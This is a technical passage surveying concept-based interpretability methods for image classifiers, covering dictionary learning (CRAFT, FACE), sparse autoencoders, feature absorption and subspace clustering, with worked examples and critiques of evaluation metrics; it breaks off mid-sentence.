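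In the three-unit example, the output is a weighted sum, so each atom's Sobol index is proportional to the square of its contribution. In a crop with 1 of each atom, legs contributes 1.5 and grass contributes −0.5, so their indices are 0.9 and 0.1. In a crop with 1 of legs and 3 of grass, the contributions are 1.5 and −1.5, so both indices are 0.5. The index therefore does not distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it.

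The last step produces a heat map for each atom. For a new image, CRAFT keeps $D$ fixed, finds the best non-negative coefficients and uses gradients to trace each coefficient back to the pixels. Because the coefficients come from solving an optimisation problem rather than from a formula, CRAFT computes their gradients by differentiating the conditions that the solution satisfies.

Fel and colleagues tested whether these explanations help people predict a network's answers on new images. For a biased classifier of huskies and wolves, participants were right 95.5 percent of the time after three rounds of training with CRAFT, compared with 72.7 percent with ACE and 62.9 percent without explanations. For a classifier of two fox species, participants did worse with CRAFT (49.4 percent) than without explanations (58.8 percent).

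When Fel and colleagues gave a network random weights, its most important atoms for "chain saw" mainly reflected colour. The atoms therefore depend on training as well as on the photographs. They can also change while accuracy stays almost unchanged. In *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025) repeatedly removed small weights from a ResNet-18 and retrained it. With 70 percent of the weights gone, accuracy on ten classes had fallen only from 84.2 to 84.0 percent. But the atoms for "parachute", which had mostly shown bright canopies against the sky, now mixed canopies with text, textures and buildings. Suwal and colleagues judged the atoms by eye and for only one class. The smaller network may have merged features, or ten atoms may no longer have been enough to separate them.

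### Keeping the network's predictions

Even a small reconstruction error can change the network's answer if the missing part lies in a direction that the final layer weights heavily. In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) reconstructed activations from images that a ResNet-34 had classified correctly. When they used CRAFT's dictionary for "train", the network classified only 40 percent of the reconstructions correctly.

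FACE therefore adds a second term to the NMF objective:

$$\min_{Z \ge 0,\; D \ge 0} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert A - ZD \rVert^2 + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(A)\,\Vert\,p(ZD)\big)$$

Here $p(A)$ and $p(ZD)$ are the class probabilities that the network computes from the original and the reconstructed activations. The KL divergence is zero when they agree and grows as they differ more. The absolute changes in the probabilities sum to at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. On ImageNet, FACE had an average KL divergence of 0.220 in a ResNet-34, compared with 0.240 for CRAFT and 0.359 for ICE. In MobileNetV2, a smaller network, the gap between FACE and CRAFT was larger (0.221 against 0.400).

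The new term probably did not cause these improvements. Bhusal and colleagues set $\lambda$ to $10^{-5}$ for ImageNet, which was evidently too small for the term to have a measurable effect. In a test with 10,000 ImageNet images, the average KL divergence was 0.302 for every $\lambda$ they tried from $10^{-25}$ to $10^{-5}$, and larger values of $\lambda$ increased it. The reconstructions in this test also moved about 27 percent of the probability from some classes to others.

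For the golf ball class, starting $Z$ and $D$ from FACE's usual structured values led to a KL divergence of 0.09, while starting from random values led to 1.49. FACE's advantage on ImageNet may therefore come from how it starts and runs the optimisation. The case for the extra term is stronger on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits. Bhusal and colleagues used a $\lambda$ of $10^5$ there, and the divergence in a ResNet-34 was 0.021 for FACE, compared with 0.110 for CRAFT.

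### Tying atoms to words

In ICE, CRAFT and FACE, a person names the atoms after the method finds them. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, July 2026) starts with the names instead. A language model proposes 25 short phrases for each class, such as "pointy ears" for a cat. CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, then compares each phrase with each part of each photograph. The method draws a small red circle on the photograph to direct CLIP to one location.

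These scores form the matrix $Z$, which stays fixed while the method fits a non-negative dictionary $D$ to the classifier's activations, so each atom of $D$ corresponds to a phrase from the start. For a new image, the method keeps $D$ fixed and estimates the coefficients from the classifier's activations, without using CLIP.

The names can be no more accurate than this fit. The second step does not require the "maple neck" atom of the electric guitar class to respond to maple necks, although Akash and colleagues show several photographs where it does. In a skin lesion classifier, most named atoms responded to the border of a lesion and the surrounding skin rather than to the interior, which matters more for diagnosis.

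### What insertion and deletion scores measure

The usual comparison of these methods ranks the atoms by importance and then restores or removes them. Let $a_k$ be the network's accuracy when the reconstruction contains only the top $k$ atoms, and $b_k$ its accuracy when it contains all the others. Bhusal and colleagues define

$$\text{Insertion} = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{k=1}^{r} \frac{a_{k-1} + a_k}{2}, \qquad \text{Deletion} = \frac{1}{r+1}\sum_{k=1}^{r} (b_0 - b_k)$$

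A high insertion score means that a few atoms are enough to restore the correct prediction, and a high deletion score means that the network soon fails as atoms are removed. The table gives results for ResNet-34 on ImageNet with 25 atoms per class. Bhusal and colleagues ran the comparison on 10 classes, and Akash and colleagues on 500.

| Method | Insertion, 10 classes | Deletion, 10 classes | Insertion, 500 classes | Deletion, 500 classes |
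|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 0.691 | 0.510 | – | – |
| ICE | 0.908 | 0.484 | 0.907 | 0.545 |
| CRAFT | 0.932 | 0.752 | 0.918 | 0.808 |
| FACE | 0.969 | 0.891 | 0.952 | 0.939 |
| Language-anchored | – | – | 0.973 | 0.902 |

The scores are easier to interpret as numbers of atoms. If the network's answer for each image switches between right and wrong only once, the insertion scores on the 10 classes mean that it needed an average of 1.3 atoms from FACE, 2.2 from CRAFT or 2.8 from ICE to recover the right answer. On the same assumption, removing an average of 2.8 atoms from FACE, 6.4 from CRAFT or 13.4 from ICE made the answer wrong.

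These scores favor dictionaries that put everything into one atom. If one atom equaled the class mean and the other 24 were never active, restoring that atom would give the right answer at once, and removing it would leave nothing. The dictionary would get the highest possible scores, about 0.98 for insertion and 0.96 for deletion, without separating legs from grass. Real dictionaries can come close. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, FACE's importance scores were so unequal that a single atom must have had over 80 percent of the total on average. For a classifier of eye diseases, Akash and colleagues report an insertion score of 0.98 for all four methods they compared, so one atom from any of the dictionaries was enough to give the right answer.

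The highest possible score also rises with the number of atoms. When Akash and colleagues increased the dictionary from 10 to 100 atoms, the insertion score rose from 0.941 to 0.992. If they used the same formula as Bhusal and colleagues, the maximum rose from 0.950 to 0.995, which would account for most of the improvement.

The failure is worse in a vision transformer. Akash and colleagues applied their method to the transformer's patch tokens and got an insertion score of 0.98 but a deletion score of only 0.02. They attribute the low deletion score to the class token, which they left unchanged and which already carried the information needed for the answer. But if removing every atom hardly affects accuracy, the insertion test must also start with nearly full accuracy, so the high insertion score gives no information about the atoms.

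Akash and colleagues also tested whether language matters by letting the method learn $Z$ instead of fixing it to CLIP's scores. Accuracy on the reconstructions stayed at 100 percent, but the deletion score fell from 0.902 to 0.507. They conclude that language helps the method find directions that matter to the classifier. However, the coefficients in this test were neither tied to language nor fixed, so either change could explain the drop. Fixing $Z$ to the scores for phrases about an unrelated class would separate the two explanations.

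### Which atoms are special to the class?

A dictionary fitted only to zebra crops contains whatever helps to reconstruct them. The fit uses no images of other classes, so it cannot distinguish what zebras share with those classes from what sets them apart. CRAFT's atoms for "chain saw" include the engine and the blade, but also a human head, jeans, vegetation and a tree trunk. With a single atom, NMF returns something close to the raw class mean, which also mixes shared features with distinctive ones.

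Sobol indices take the network's later layers into account, but when they are computed for the logit of one class, they don't measure how much each concept affects the choice between that class and another. Suppose the three-unit layer has the weights (1, −2, 0.5) for horse. Legs then add 1.5 to both the zebra and the horse logit, so they have no effect on the choice between the two. Grass lowers the zebra logit by 0.5 and the horse logit by 1.5, so it favours zebra by 1. For a crop with 1 of each atom, the Sobol indices for the zebra logit were 0.9 for legs and 0.1 for grass, but for the difference between the two logits they are 0 for legs and 1 for grass.

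Neither FACE's extra term nor the insertion and deletion scores identify the atoms that distinguish zebras from horses. The extra term does depend on other classes, because class probabilities depend on differences between logits. The scores do too, because the correct class has to beat every other class. But the extra term is computed on the whole reconstruction, and the scores evaluate a ranking of atoms.

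One remedy is to calculate importance from logit differences, as in the example. Another is to measure how much of each atom appears in images of other classes, but a zebra dictionary may have no atom for a saddle or a bus window and will represent those features with its other atoms. Using text instead of images does not solve the problem, because the method still fits each class separately and the same phrase can have different atoms in two classes. The comparison is easier with a single dictionary for all classes, such as one learned by a sparse autoencoder.

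### Comparing dictionaries with supervised concepts

If many dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well, human labels might help choose between them. Rocchi and colleagues take their labelled concepts from concept bottleneck models. These models learn to predict concepts chosen by people, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then predict the class from those concepts. Each model also has a dictionary, with one direction for each labelled concept.

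To compare the two kinds of dictionary, Rocchi and colleagues use the concept cone, the set of all vectors that a dictionary's atoms can form without negative coefficients:

$$C_D = \left\{ \textstyle\sum_j \alpha_j d_j \;:\; \alpha_j \ge 0 \right\}$$

An unsupervised dictionary can reproduce a supervised concept exactly if the concept's direction lies in the dictionary's cone. Coverage measures how much of the supervised directions a sparse combination of atoms can reproduce. Two dictionaries that reconstruct the same crops, as in the earlier example of non-uniqueness, can differ in coverage because their cones differ. The cone of the legs and grass atoms contains the narrower cone of (3, 1, 4) and (1, 3, 4).

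Rocchi and colleagues compared trained sparse autoencoders with untrained ones, whose atoms were random. The table gives coverage on ImageNet, along with $R^2$, the share of variance in the supervised concepts' activations that a linear map can predict from the autoencoder's activations.

| Network | Coverage, trained | Coverage, random | $R^2$, trained | $R^2$, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.17 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
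| Vision transformer | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| DINOv2 | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.27 |

The random dictionaries had far higher coverage than the trained ones because their atoms point in all directions and form a wide cone that contains almost any vector. Training concentrates the atoms where the activations lie. Rocchi and colleagues therefore advise against using coverage alone.

Prediction scores distinguish trained dictionaries from random ones better, but the gap is sometimes small. On a set of bird photographs, a random dictionary in ResNet-50 predicted the supervised concepts with an $R^2$ of 0.85, compared with 0.96 for a trained one. As with linear probes on random layers, a high score shows only that the concepts can be decoded.

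## Sparse autoencoders fitted to all classes

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces the separate dictionaries with one much larger dictionary for all classes. Training uses no class labels, so finding the part of the dictionary that represents zebra is a separate step.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

For each atom $d_i$, the encoder computes a latent $a_i$, the amount of that atom to use. The decoder then adds up the atoms in those amounts to reconstruct the activation vector $h$:

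$$a_i = \max(0,\; e_i \cdot h + \beta_i), \qquad \hat{h} = b + \sum_i a_i d_i$$

Here $e_i$ and $\beta_i$ are the encoder's weights and bias for latent $i$, and $b$ is an offset shared by all inputs. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) fitted an SAE with 49,152 latents to a layer of CLIP that has only 768 units. Training a ReLU SAE minimises

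$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i$$

averaged over many activation vectors. The second term, called the L1 penalty, pushes most latents to zero. Designers usually fix the length of every atom at 1, since training could otherwise evade the penalty by lengthening the atoms and shrinking the latents.

With more atoms than units, many codes reconstruct the same vector equally well, and the sparsity penalty is meant to select the right one. Suppose a layer of two units stores four features in the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), as in one of the small networks of Elhage and colleagues, and that the dictionary contains exactly these atoms. The vector (1, 0) is 1 times the first atom, but it is also 2 times the first plus 1 times the third. The penalty is $\lambda$ for the first code and $3\lambda$ for the second, so training favours the code with a single active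 feature. This works only if the features seldom occur together. When the first and third are equally active, they cancel out, and no code can recover them.

The sparsest code can also be wrong. In the earlier colour example, a red object next to a blue one produces the same activations, (1, 1), as a purple object. Separate latents for red and blue would have a penalty of $2\lambda$. An atom for purple, (0.71, 0.71), needs a latent of 1.41 and so has a penalty of $1.41\lambda$. An SAE with all three atoms would therefore code both scenes as purple.

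The L1 penalty also makes latents too small. If $h = 3d$ for a single atom $d$, the loss $(3 - a)^2 + \lambda a$ is lowest at $a = 3 - \lambda/2$ rather than at 3. The top-k SAE avoids this by dropping the penalty and instead keeping the $k$ largest latents for each input and setting the rest to zero. The BatchTopK variant keeps the $nk$ largest latents across a batch of $n$ inputs, so a crowded photograph can have more active latents than a plain one. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each latent.

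### Choosing the latents of a class

The simplest way to find the latents for zebra is to count how often each one activates on zebra photographs. Lim and colleagues count the patches in the class's training images on which a latent exceeds a small threshold. Averaging the latent's value instead also accounts for how strongly it activates.

Other rules compare the class with the rest. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, select the latents whose mean activations differ most between the two groups. Benou and Riklin Raviv (2026), in *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models*, use the correlation between a latent and a label that is 1 for the class and 0 otherwise. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the mutual information between a latent's firing and the class.

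A fourth rule ranks latents by their contribution to the class logit. For a layer that feeds directly into a linear classifier, *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) computes this contribution as the latent's mean activation times $d_i \cdot w_c$, the same quantity that ICE uses as an atom's importance.

The invented latents in this table show how much the choice of rule can matter.

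| Latent | Fires on zebras (%) | Mean on zebras | Mean on other images | Difference | Zebra logit per unit | Mean effect on zebra logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 100 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Grass | 80 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Stripes | 90 | 2.7 | 0.1 | 2.6 | 1 | 2.7 |
| Upright mane | 60 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 3 | 3.6 |

Ranking the latents for zebras by firing frequency puts daylight first, while mean activation puts grass first, the difference of means puts stripes first, and the effect on the zebra logit puts the mane first. Firing frequency and mean activation favor features that are typical of zebra images, and the difference of means favors features from which the class can be decoded. Only the effect on the logit measures how much the network uses a latent to predict the class, and only for a layer that feeds directly into the final weights. Like CRAFT's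 Sobol indices, it ignores what a latent adds to the logits of other classes.

Real dictionaries contain latents like the daylight one. Fel, Wang and colleagues found three latents in DINOv2 that were weakly active across the whole dataset and encoded whether a patch was at the left, right or bottom of the image. Ranking latents by frequency would put these three near the top for every class.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) keeps all the latents and averages the whole code over each class's training images, at several layers of an ImageNet classifier. When the classifier labels a new image "zebra", the method compares the image's codes with the zebra averages, and a low cosine similarity suggests that the image is unlike anything in the training data. For a vision transformer, a familiar image scored higher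 than one from an unfamiliar dataset 92.4 percent of the time, compared with 89.4 percent for the best of seven other methods. For ResNet-50, the method was barely better than the best alternative (89.6 against 89.3 percent).

### Rebuilding activations from a few latents

Lim and colleagues tested whether CLIP's classifications depend on the latents that fire most often on each class. CLIP classifies an image by comparing its embedding with the embedding of each class name. They replaced the activations of the second-to-last layer with the SAE's reconstruction. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 68.3 to 64.8 percent when all latents were kept, and to 0.1 percent, no better than guessing, when all were switched off. Switching off a class's most frequent latents greatly reduced accuracy, while switching off the same number of random latents, or of the most frequent latents across the whole dataset,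 made little difference until the number was large.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention*, used the same procedure to compare SAE designs. Their own design replaces ReLU with sparsemax, which subtracts a threshold from every score, sets negative results to zero and picks the threshold so that the rest add up to 1. Scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1 become 0.6, 0.4 and 0, while scores of 1.5, 0.2 and 0.1 become 1, 0 and 0, so the number of active latents varies with the input. The full design also computes the encoder and decoder from one shared set of concept vectors. The table gives CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet when the reconstruction contains only the most frequent latents of a class.

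| SAE | Top 1 (%) | Top 5 (%) | Top 10 (%) | Top 50 (%) | All 49,152 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3.1 | 15.8 | 22.2 | 34.9 | 63.7 |
| Sparsemax, separate encoder and decoder | 7.9 | 29.9 | 39.7 | 55.3 | 64.7 |
| Sparsemax, shared concept vectors | 10.9 | 33.5 | 42.1 | 60.0 | 65.1 |

The three SAEs preserve accuracy about equally well when all latents are used, but 50 latents per class recover most of the accuracy in one SAE and only about half in another. All three were fitted to the same layer of the same network, so the number of latents that a class seems to need depends partly on the SAE.

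The scores for small numbers of latents may also be too high, because both studies appear to choose which latents to keep using each image's true class. This blocks latents typical of other classes and so reveals part of the answer, much as the true label did in the class-specific filters of Guo and colleagues. It could explain why reconstructions from 10 or 50 latents gave higher accuracy than CLIP's original activations on satellite images and textures, and why a top-k SAE scored 57.9 percent on food photographs with 50 latents per class but 55.0 percent with all of them. Wang and colleagues suggest that dropping the other latents removes noise. Choosing the latents by the class that CLIP itself predicts would help distinguish the two explanations.

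### Telling the turtle from the beach

A latent can activate on many images of a class because of where people take the photographs. For example, about 75 percent of ImageNet's images of leatherback sea turtles show a beach. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) sorts the latents of each class into three types: target latents, which are needed to recognise the class; context latents, which only accompany it; and bias latents, which are context latents that activate unusually strongly on the class.

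Choi and Lim use the image patches on which a latent fires as a mask. Let $P$ be the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the image and of the class name. Necessity is $P$ for the whole image divided by $P$ with the masked region removed, and sufficiency is $P$ for the masked region alone divided by $P$ for the whole image. They average each ratio over the images of the class, and the alignment score is the mean of the two averages.

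Suppose a turtle photograph has a similarity of 0.30. Removing the shell lowers the similarity to 0.20, and the shell alone has a similarity of 0.27, so the shell latent scores (0.30/0.20 + 0.27/0.30)/2 = 1.2. Removing the beach lowers the similarity only to 0.29, and the beach alone has a similarity of 0.18, so the beach latent scores about 0.82. Latents that score well above the class's average count as targets. Among the others, those whose mean activation on the class is at least one standard deviation above average count as biases.

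ImageNet and the other image collections that Choi and Lim examined had an average of 2.45 bias latents per class, though this number depends on where they set the threshold. One connected bridegrooms with East Asian settings. To check that latents track what is in the image, they picked the best latent for each attribute in six annotated datasets and measured its F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

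Precision is the share of images the latent selects that have the attribute, and recall is the share of images with the attribute that the latent selects. The average was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the better of two captioning models.

They also divided ImageNet's validation images by whether the target and bias latents were stronger or weaker than usual for the class, and ran 34 other classifiers on them. Accuracy was highest when both latents were strong, lower when only the target was strong, lower still when only the bias was strong, and lowest when both were weak. The classifiers therefore do better on typical backgrounds, but a clear view of the object matters more. This is a correlation, and photographs with weak latents may be harder for other reasons.

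ConceptScope's masks rest on the assumption that a latent represents something at the location where it fires. Fel, Wang and colleagues found latents in DINOv2 that violate this assumption. They fitted a dictionary of 32,000 atoms, with 8 active per token, and ranked the latents by their effect on the logits of a linear ImageNet classifier. For several classes, including rabbit, fox and cat, one of the top three latents was active across much of the image but not on the animal. These "Elsewhere" latents stop firing when the animal is masked, so they are not background detectors. Attention presumably carries information about the animal to the patches where they fire.

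A heat map of such a latent would highlight the grass and wrongly suggest that the classifier relies on the background. ConceptScope could also mislabel the latent. Removing the latent's region would leave the rabbit in view, so ConceptScope would probably label the latent as context or bias, even though it depends on the rabbit. ConceptScope uses CLIP rather than DINOv2, so whether this happens in practice depends on whether CLIP has similar latents.

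### Checking latents against human annotations

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, tested SAEs against human labels on a larger scale. They used bird photographs labelled with attributes such as breast pattern, and everyday scenes labelled with the objects in them. For each label, they looked for the latent whose firing best matched the labelled images, measured by F1. They also tried groups of up to three latents, treating a group as active if any member fired. To build a group, they took the best latent first, set aside the images it covered, and then looked for a latent that covered the remaining ones.

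Groups always matched the labels better than single latents did. An SAE with random weights did much worse, so the matches depend on training. This comparison is useful because the untrained SAE scored higher than the trained ones on one established measure of SAE quality. But every trained SAE did much worse than a linear probe fitted to the same label, so the embeddings contained information about the attributes that neither single latents nor small groups isolated.

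A latent can match the label "spotted breast" without detecting spots, for example by detecting a species that usually has them. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image-editing model to make pairs of photographs that differ in one attribute, such as a plain or a spotted breast, or a street with or without a car. A matched latent should switch on when the edit adds the attribute and off when the edit removes it. For top-k SAEs on birds, matching improved as the dictionary grew to 2,048 latents, but the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. On everyday scenes, the largest dictionaries also usually matched labels better but responded to edits worse, presumably because a bigger dictionary has more latents that match a label by chance. Klotz and colleagues recommend medium-sized dictionaries. Their test does not show whether the network uses a latent.

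The matches also depend on how a method combines latents. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) requires all the latents in a group to fire, rather than any one. This suits latents that are too broad, while the rule of Klotz and colleagues suits latents that are too narrow.

Combining latents can help isolate a class because a single ReLU latent has only one flat boundary, while several latents that must all fire enclose a region with several flat sides. Such a combination can isolate the class if no other images have activations inside the smallest convex region containing the class's activations. Top-k latents can have more complicated regions, because whether one fires also depends on the other latents' pre-activations.

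Zhang, Lin and colleagues fitted SAEs to DINOv3 embeddings of ten ImageNet classes. For tench, a fish, the best ReLU latent in one SAE had an F1 of 0.446, and five latents together reached 0.768. (A latent that fired on every image would score about 0.18.) Tench was also the class that a linear classifier separated most easily from the others, so a good linear boundary existed, but SAE training had not put a latent there. The study also covered five classes of Yelp reviews, one per star rating. With ReLU SAEs, 13 of the 15 classes were detected best by several latents. When top-k SAEs were included, 12 were detected best by a single top-k latent. So the need for several latents does not show that the network itself represents a class in several parts.

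### Do latents beat plain probes?

An SAE code is computed from the activations, so it contains no information beyond theirs. It can improve a probe only by making that information easier to use, which should help most when labels are few or unreliable.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no questions about text, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page, using activations from the language model Gemma-2-9B. Their SAE probes were logistic regressions fitted to the 16 or 128 latents whose mean activation differed most between the yes and no examples. They compared these probes with five standard methods applied to the raw activations. For each question, they chose the method that did best on validation data, first from the standard methods alone and then with the SAE probes included, and compared the two choices on test data. An SAE probe did best on validation data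 for 14 of the 113 questions, but including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test result.

They found that SAE probes had no benefit over ordinary ones when labels were scarce, classes were unbalanced or some labels were wrong. SAE probes often did worse on test texts that differed from the training texts, such as those in another language, partly because they used irrelevant latents. One probe for the phrase "living room" used eight latents, including one for scientific equipment, and it transferred better with only the latent for mentions of living rooms.

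Later work suggests that the encoder causes some of the loss. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) repeated the probing task and got the same score, 92.21, from SAE codes and from raw activations. Optimising the sparse code for each input, instead of computing it with the encoder, raised the score to 92.38. This method beat the raw activations on six of eight datasets, but its average gain across all eight was only 0.2 points.

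For images, *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) fitted linear ImageNet classifiers to SAE codes. For very sparse SAEs, accuracy improved when the classifier used the encoder's scores before the activation function set most of them to zero. This is unsurprising because those scores are weighted sums of the original activations, so a linear classifier on them is an ordinary linear probe. Sparsity may reduce accuracy only slightly, though. In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026), probes on raw features or SAE latents from DINOv3 identified 100 image classes with over 90 percent accuracy in 18 of 19 cases. Results for CLIP were weaker.

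The best argument for SAEs is that, unlike probes, they don't need labels. An SAE can find a beach latent even if nobody suspected that beaches matter. Kantamneni and colleagues do not rule out such uses, but they warn that when they tried to find spurious correlations and faulty datasets, simple methods without SAEs worked about as well.

Another response is to build sparsity into the network. Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (*Sparse CLIP*, 2026) gave CLIP a final layer of 55,296 ReLU units, of which 0.66 percent were active on average, and trained it on its usual task of matching images with texts. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 77.1 percent, compared with 78.0 percent for an ordinary CLIP of the same size, but its average over six such benchmarks was higher, at 75.6 percent compared with 75.1. The sparse model was worse at finding the right image for a caption. As with the sparse final layers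 of Wong and colleagues, the features describe the new network, not the original one.

### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting occurs when an SAE divides one concept among several latents. A large dictionary might have separate latents for zebra heads, zebra herds and distant zebras instead of a single zebra latent. Concepts that form a curve in activation space are especially prone to splitting, because it takes many straight directions to cover a curve. Splitting makes each latent look rarer and less important to the class than the whole concept is. An engineer who switches off one of the latents may wrongly conclude that the network hardly uses the concept.

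Absorption is harder to notice. A general latent, such as one for animals, fails to activate on some inputs it should cover, and a more specific latent activates instead. The sparsity penalty can cause this by the same arithmetic as in the colour example. Suppose one unit encodes "animal" and another "stripes", so a horse produces (1, 0) and a zebra (1, 1). Separate animal and stripes latents have a total penalty of $2\lambda$ on every zebra, while a single zebra latent has a penalty of $1.41\lambda$. The loss is therefore lower if the animal latent is inactive on zebras. The encoder can do this by subtracting the second unit from the first, which gives 1 on horses and 0 on zebras.

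The images that activate this latent show horses, dogs and cows, so an engineer would reasonably name it "animal". It never fires on zebra images, so none of the four ranking rules would select it for the zebra class. Removing it would leave the zebra logit unchanged, but that would not show that the network recognises zebras without using the fact that they are animals, because the zebra atom contains the animal direction.

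Zhang, Lin and colleagues measured absorption in SAEs for the language model Gemma-2-2B, using spelling as an exact label. In a top-k SAE with 40 active latents, the latent for tokens beginning with "s" missed 682 of them. A latent for the fragment "st" fired instead on 306 of these, but it also fired on tokens such as "estanding", which do not begin with "s". Almost none of the absorbing latents fired only where the general latent did, and about half of the tokens that activated them began with a different letter. Absorption in these SAEs was therefore not simply a subclass taking inputs from its superclass.

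In most of the missed cases, the general latent's score was positive but too low to be among the 40 largest. As more latents were allowed to be active, the probability that the general latent fired alongside the specific one rose from 0.41 to 0.91 and then to 0.99, but the latents also became more polysemantic.

Matryoshka SAEs are trained to reduce absorption. They nest small dictionaries inside larger ones, and each dictionary must reconstruct the activations on its own, so a general latent in the smallest dictionary cannot rely on a specific latent that exists only in a larger one. In tests by Klotz and colleagues, this training did not make the latents more reliable detectors. On everyday scenes, Matryoshka latents responded less accurately to the removal of an object than those of the three other designs.

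## Subspaces and curved surfaces as the units of a class

An SAE may split a concept among many latents because the concept varies continuously. Zebras, for example, can face in any direction. Suppose a layer encodes a zebra's heading $\theta$ in two units, as $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, and outputs (0, 0) when there is no zebra. If a set of photographs covers all headings evenly, the class mean is (0, 0), the same as for other images, so no linear probe can do better than a constant guess. But the vector's length is 1 for every zebra and 0 for everything else. The plane as a whole identifies the class, and the position within it gives the heading.

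Manifold capacity depends on how many directions a class spreads along, but it does not identify concepts among those directions. Other methods look for the subspaces, or for curved surfaces inside them, which are manifolds in the usual mathematical sense.

### Sparse subspace clustering

Elhamifar and Vidal (2012), in *Sparse Subspace Clustering*, base their method on the observation that images of one class often lie near a low-dimensional subspace. Their examples are photographs of one face under changing light and copies of one handwritten digit with different rotations and thicknesses. The method takes unlabeled vectors and must determine which ones share a subspace.

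First, it writes every vector as a weighted sum of the others, with the smallest possible total weight. If the columns of $H$ are the vectors and each column of $C$ holds the weights for one of them, the problem is

$$\min_C \sum_{i,j} |c_{ij}| \quad \text{subject to} \quad H = HC, \quad c_{ii} = 0$$

The last condition rules out representing a vector as a copy of itself. Penalising the total weight favours sums with few terms, and the shortest sums usually use vectors from the same subspace.

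The vectors $p_1 = (2, 0)$ and $p_2 = (8, 0)$ lie on one line through the origin, and $q_1 = (2, 1)$ and $q_2 = (8, 4)$ lie on another. K-means with two clusters would group $p_1$ with $q_1$ and $p_2$ with $q_2$, because those pairs are close together. Sparse subspace clustering finds that $p_1 = 0.25\,p_2$ and $p_2 = 4\,p_1$, and the same relations hold for $q_1$ and $q_2$. Including $q_1$ or $q_2$ in the combination for $p_1$ would only add weight, because their second coordinates would have to cancel.

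The next step turns the weights into affinities between pairs of vectors. A vector may use another without the other using it in return, so the method adds both weights:

$$|C| + |C^T| = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 4.25 & 0 & 0 \\ 4.25 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 4.25 \\ 0 & 0 & 4.25 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Spectral clustering then treats this matrix as a graph and separates weakly connected groups. It computes the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix built from the affinities, and runs k-means on the rows of the matrix whose columns are these eigenvectors. In this example the first two eigenvectors are constant within each pair, so $p_1$ and $p_2$ have identical rows, as do $q_1$ and $q_2$. Principal component analysis then fits a basis to each cluster, giving the directions (1, 0) and (0.89, 0.45).

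Elhamifar and Vidal prove that the first step always selects vectors from the right subspace if the subspaces are independent, meaning that their dimensions add up to the dimension of the space they span together. Two lines in a plane are independent, but three are not. Suppose a third line contributes (4, 1) and (8, 2). The vector (8, 2) is twice (4, 1), but it is also half of $p_2$ plus half of $q_2$. The absolute values of the coefficients add up to 2 for the first combination and only 1 for the second, so the method picks the second and connects (8, 2) to the wrong lines. Scaling every vector to length 1 fixes this case, because the total is then 1 for the correct combination and 1.03 for the wrong one. For subspaces with more dimensions, the proof also requires large enough angles between them.

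The activations of a class may also lie on a flat surface that misses the origin. For example, the lines $x = -1$ and $x = 1$ span the same plane, so the basic method cannot tell them apart. Requiring the weights for each vector to add up to 1 adapts the method to such surfaces.

### Splitting a logit into subspaces

*Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff, 2023) applies a noise-tolerant form of subspace clustering to a classifier's activation vectors. The vectors come from individual locations in the last feature maps, usually for images of one class. Each cluster's estimated dimension determines how many principal components to keep, and the resulting subspace is a concept. A further subspace, perpendicular to all the concepts, contains the part of the activations that they don't capture.

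Any activation vector $h$ then splits into one part $h^l$ per concept and a remainder $h^\perp$. The logit splits as it does in ICE, but with one term per subspace instead of one per atom:

$$z_c = \sum_l h^l \cdot w_c + h^\perp \cdot w_c + b_c$$

Suppose a layer of three units has one concept along (1, 0, 0) and another along (2, 1, 0), which leaves (0, 0, 1) for the remainder. The vector (8, 2, 1) splits into (4, 0, 0), (4, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 1). With class weights of (1, −1, 3), these parts add 4, 2 and 3 to the logit. Their total is 9, the same as the full vector gives.

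Any independent subspaces, even random ones, give an exact split, so exactness is not evidence that the network uses these subspaces. The contribution of one concept also depends on which others are in the set. Without the second concept, the first would receive (8, 0, 0) and add 8 instead of 4. Vielhaben and colleagues require only that no two subspaces overlap, which is slightly too weak. Three lines in a plane meet this condition but allow many different splits. This is unlikely to matter in practice, because their subspaces fill only about a tenth of the layer.

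To measure how much of a class the concepts cover, Vielhaben and colleagues define completeness as

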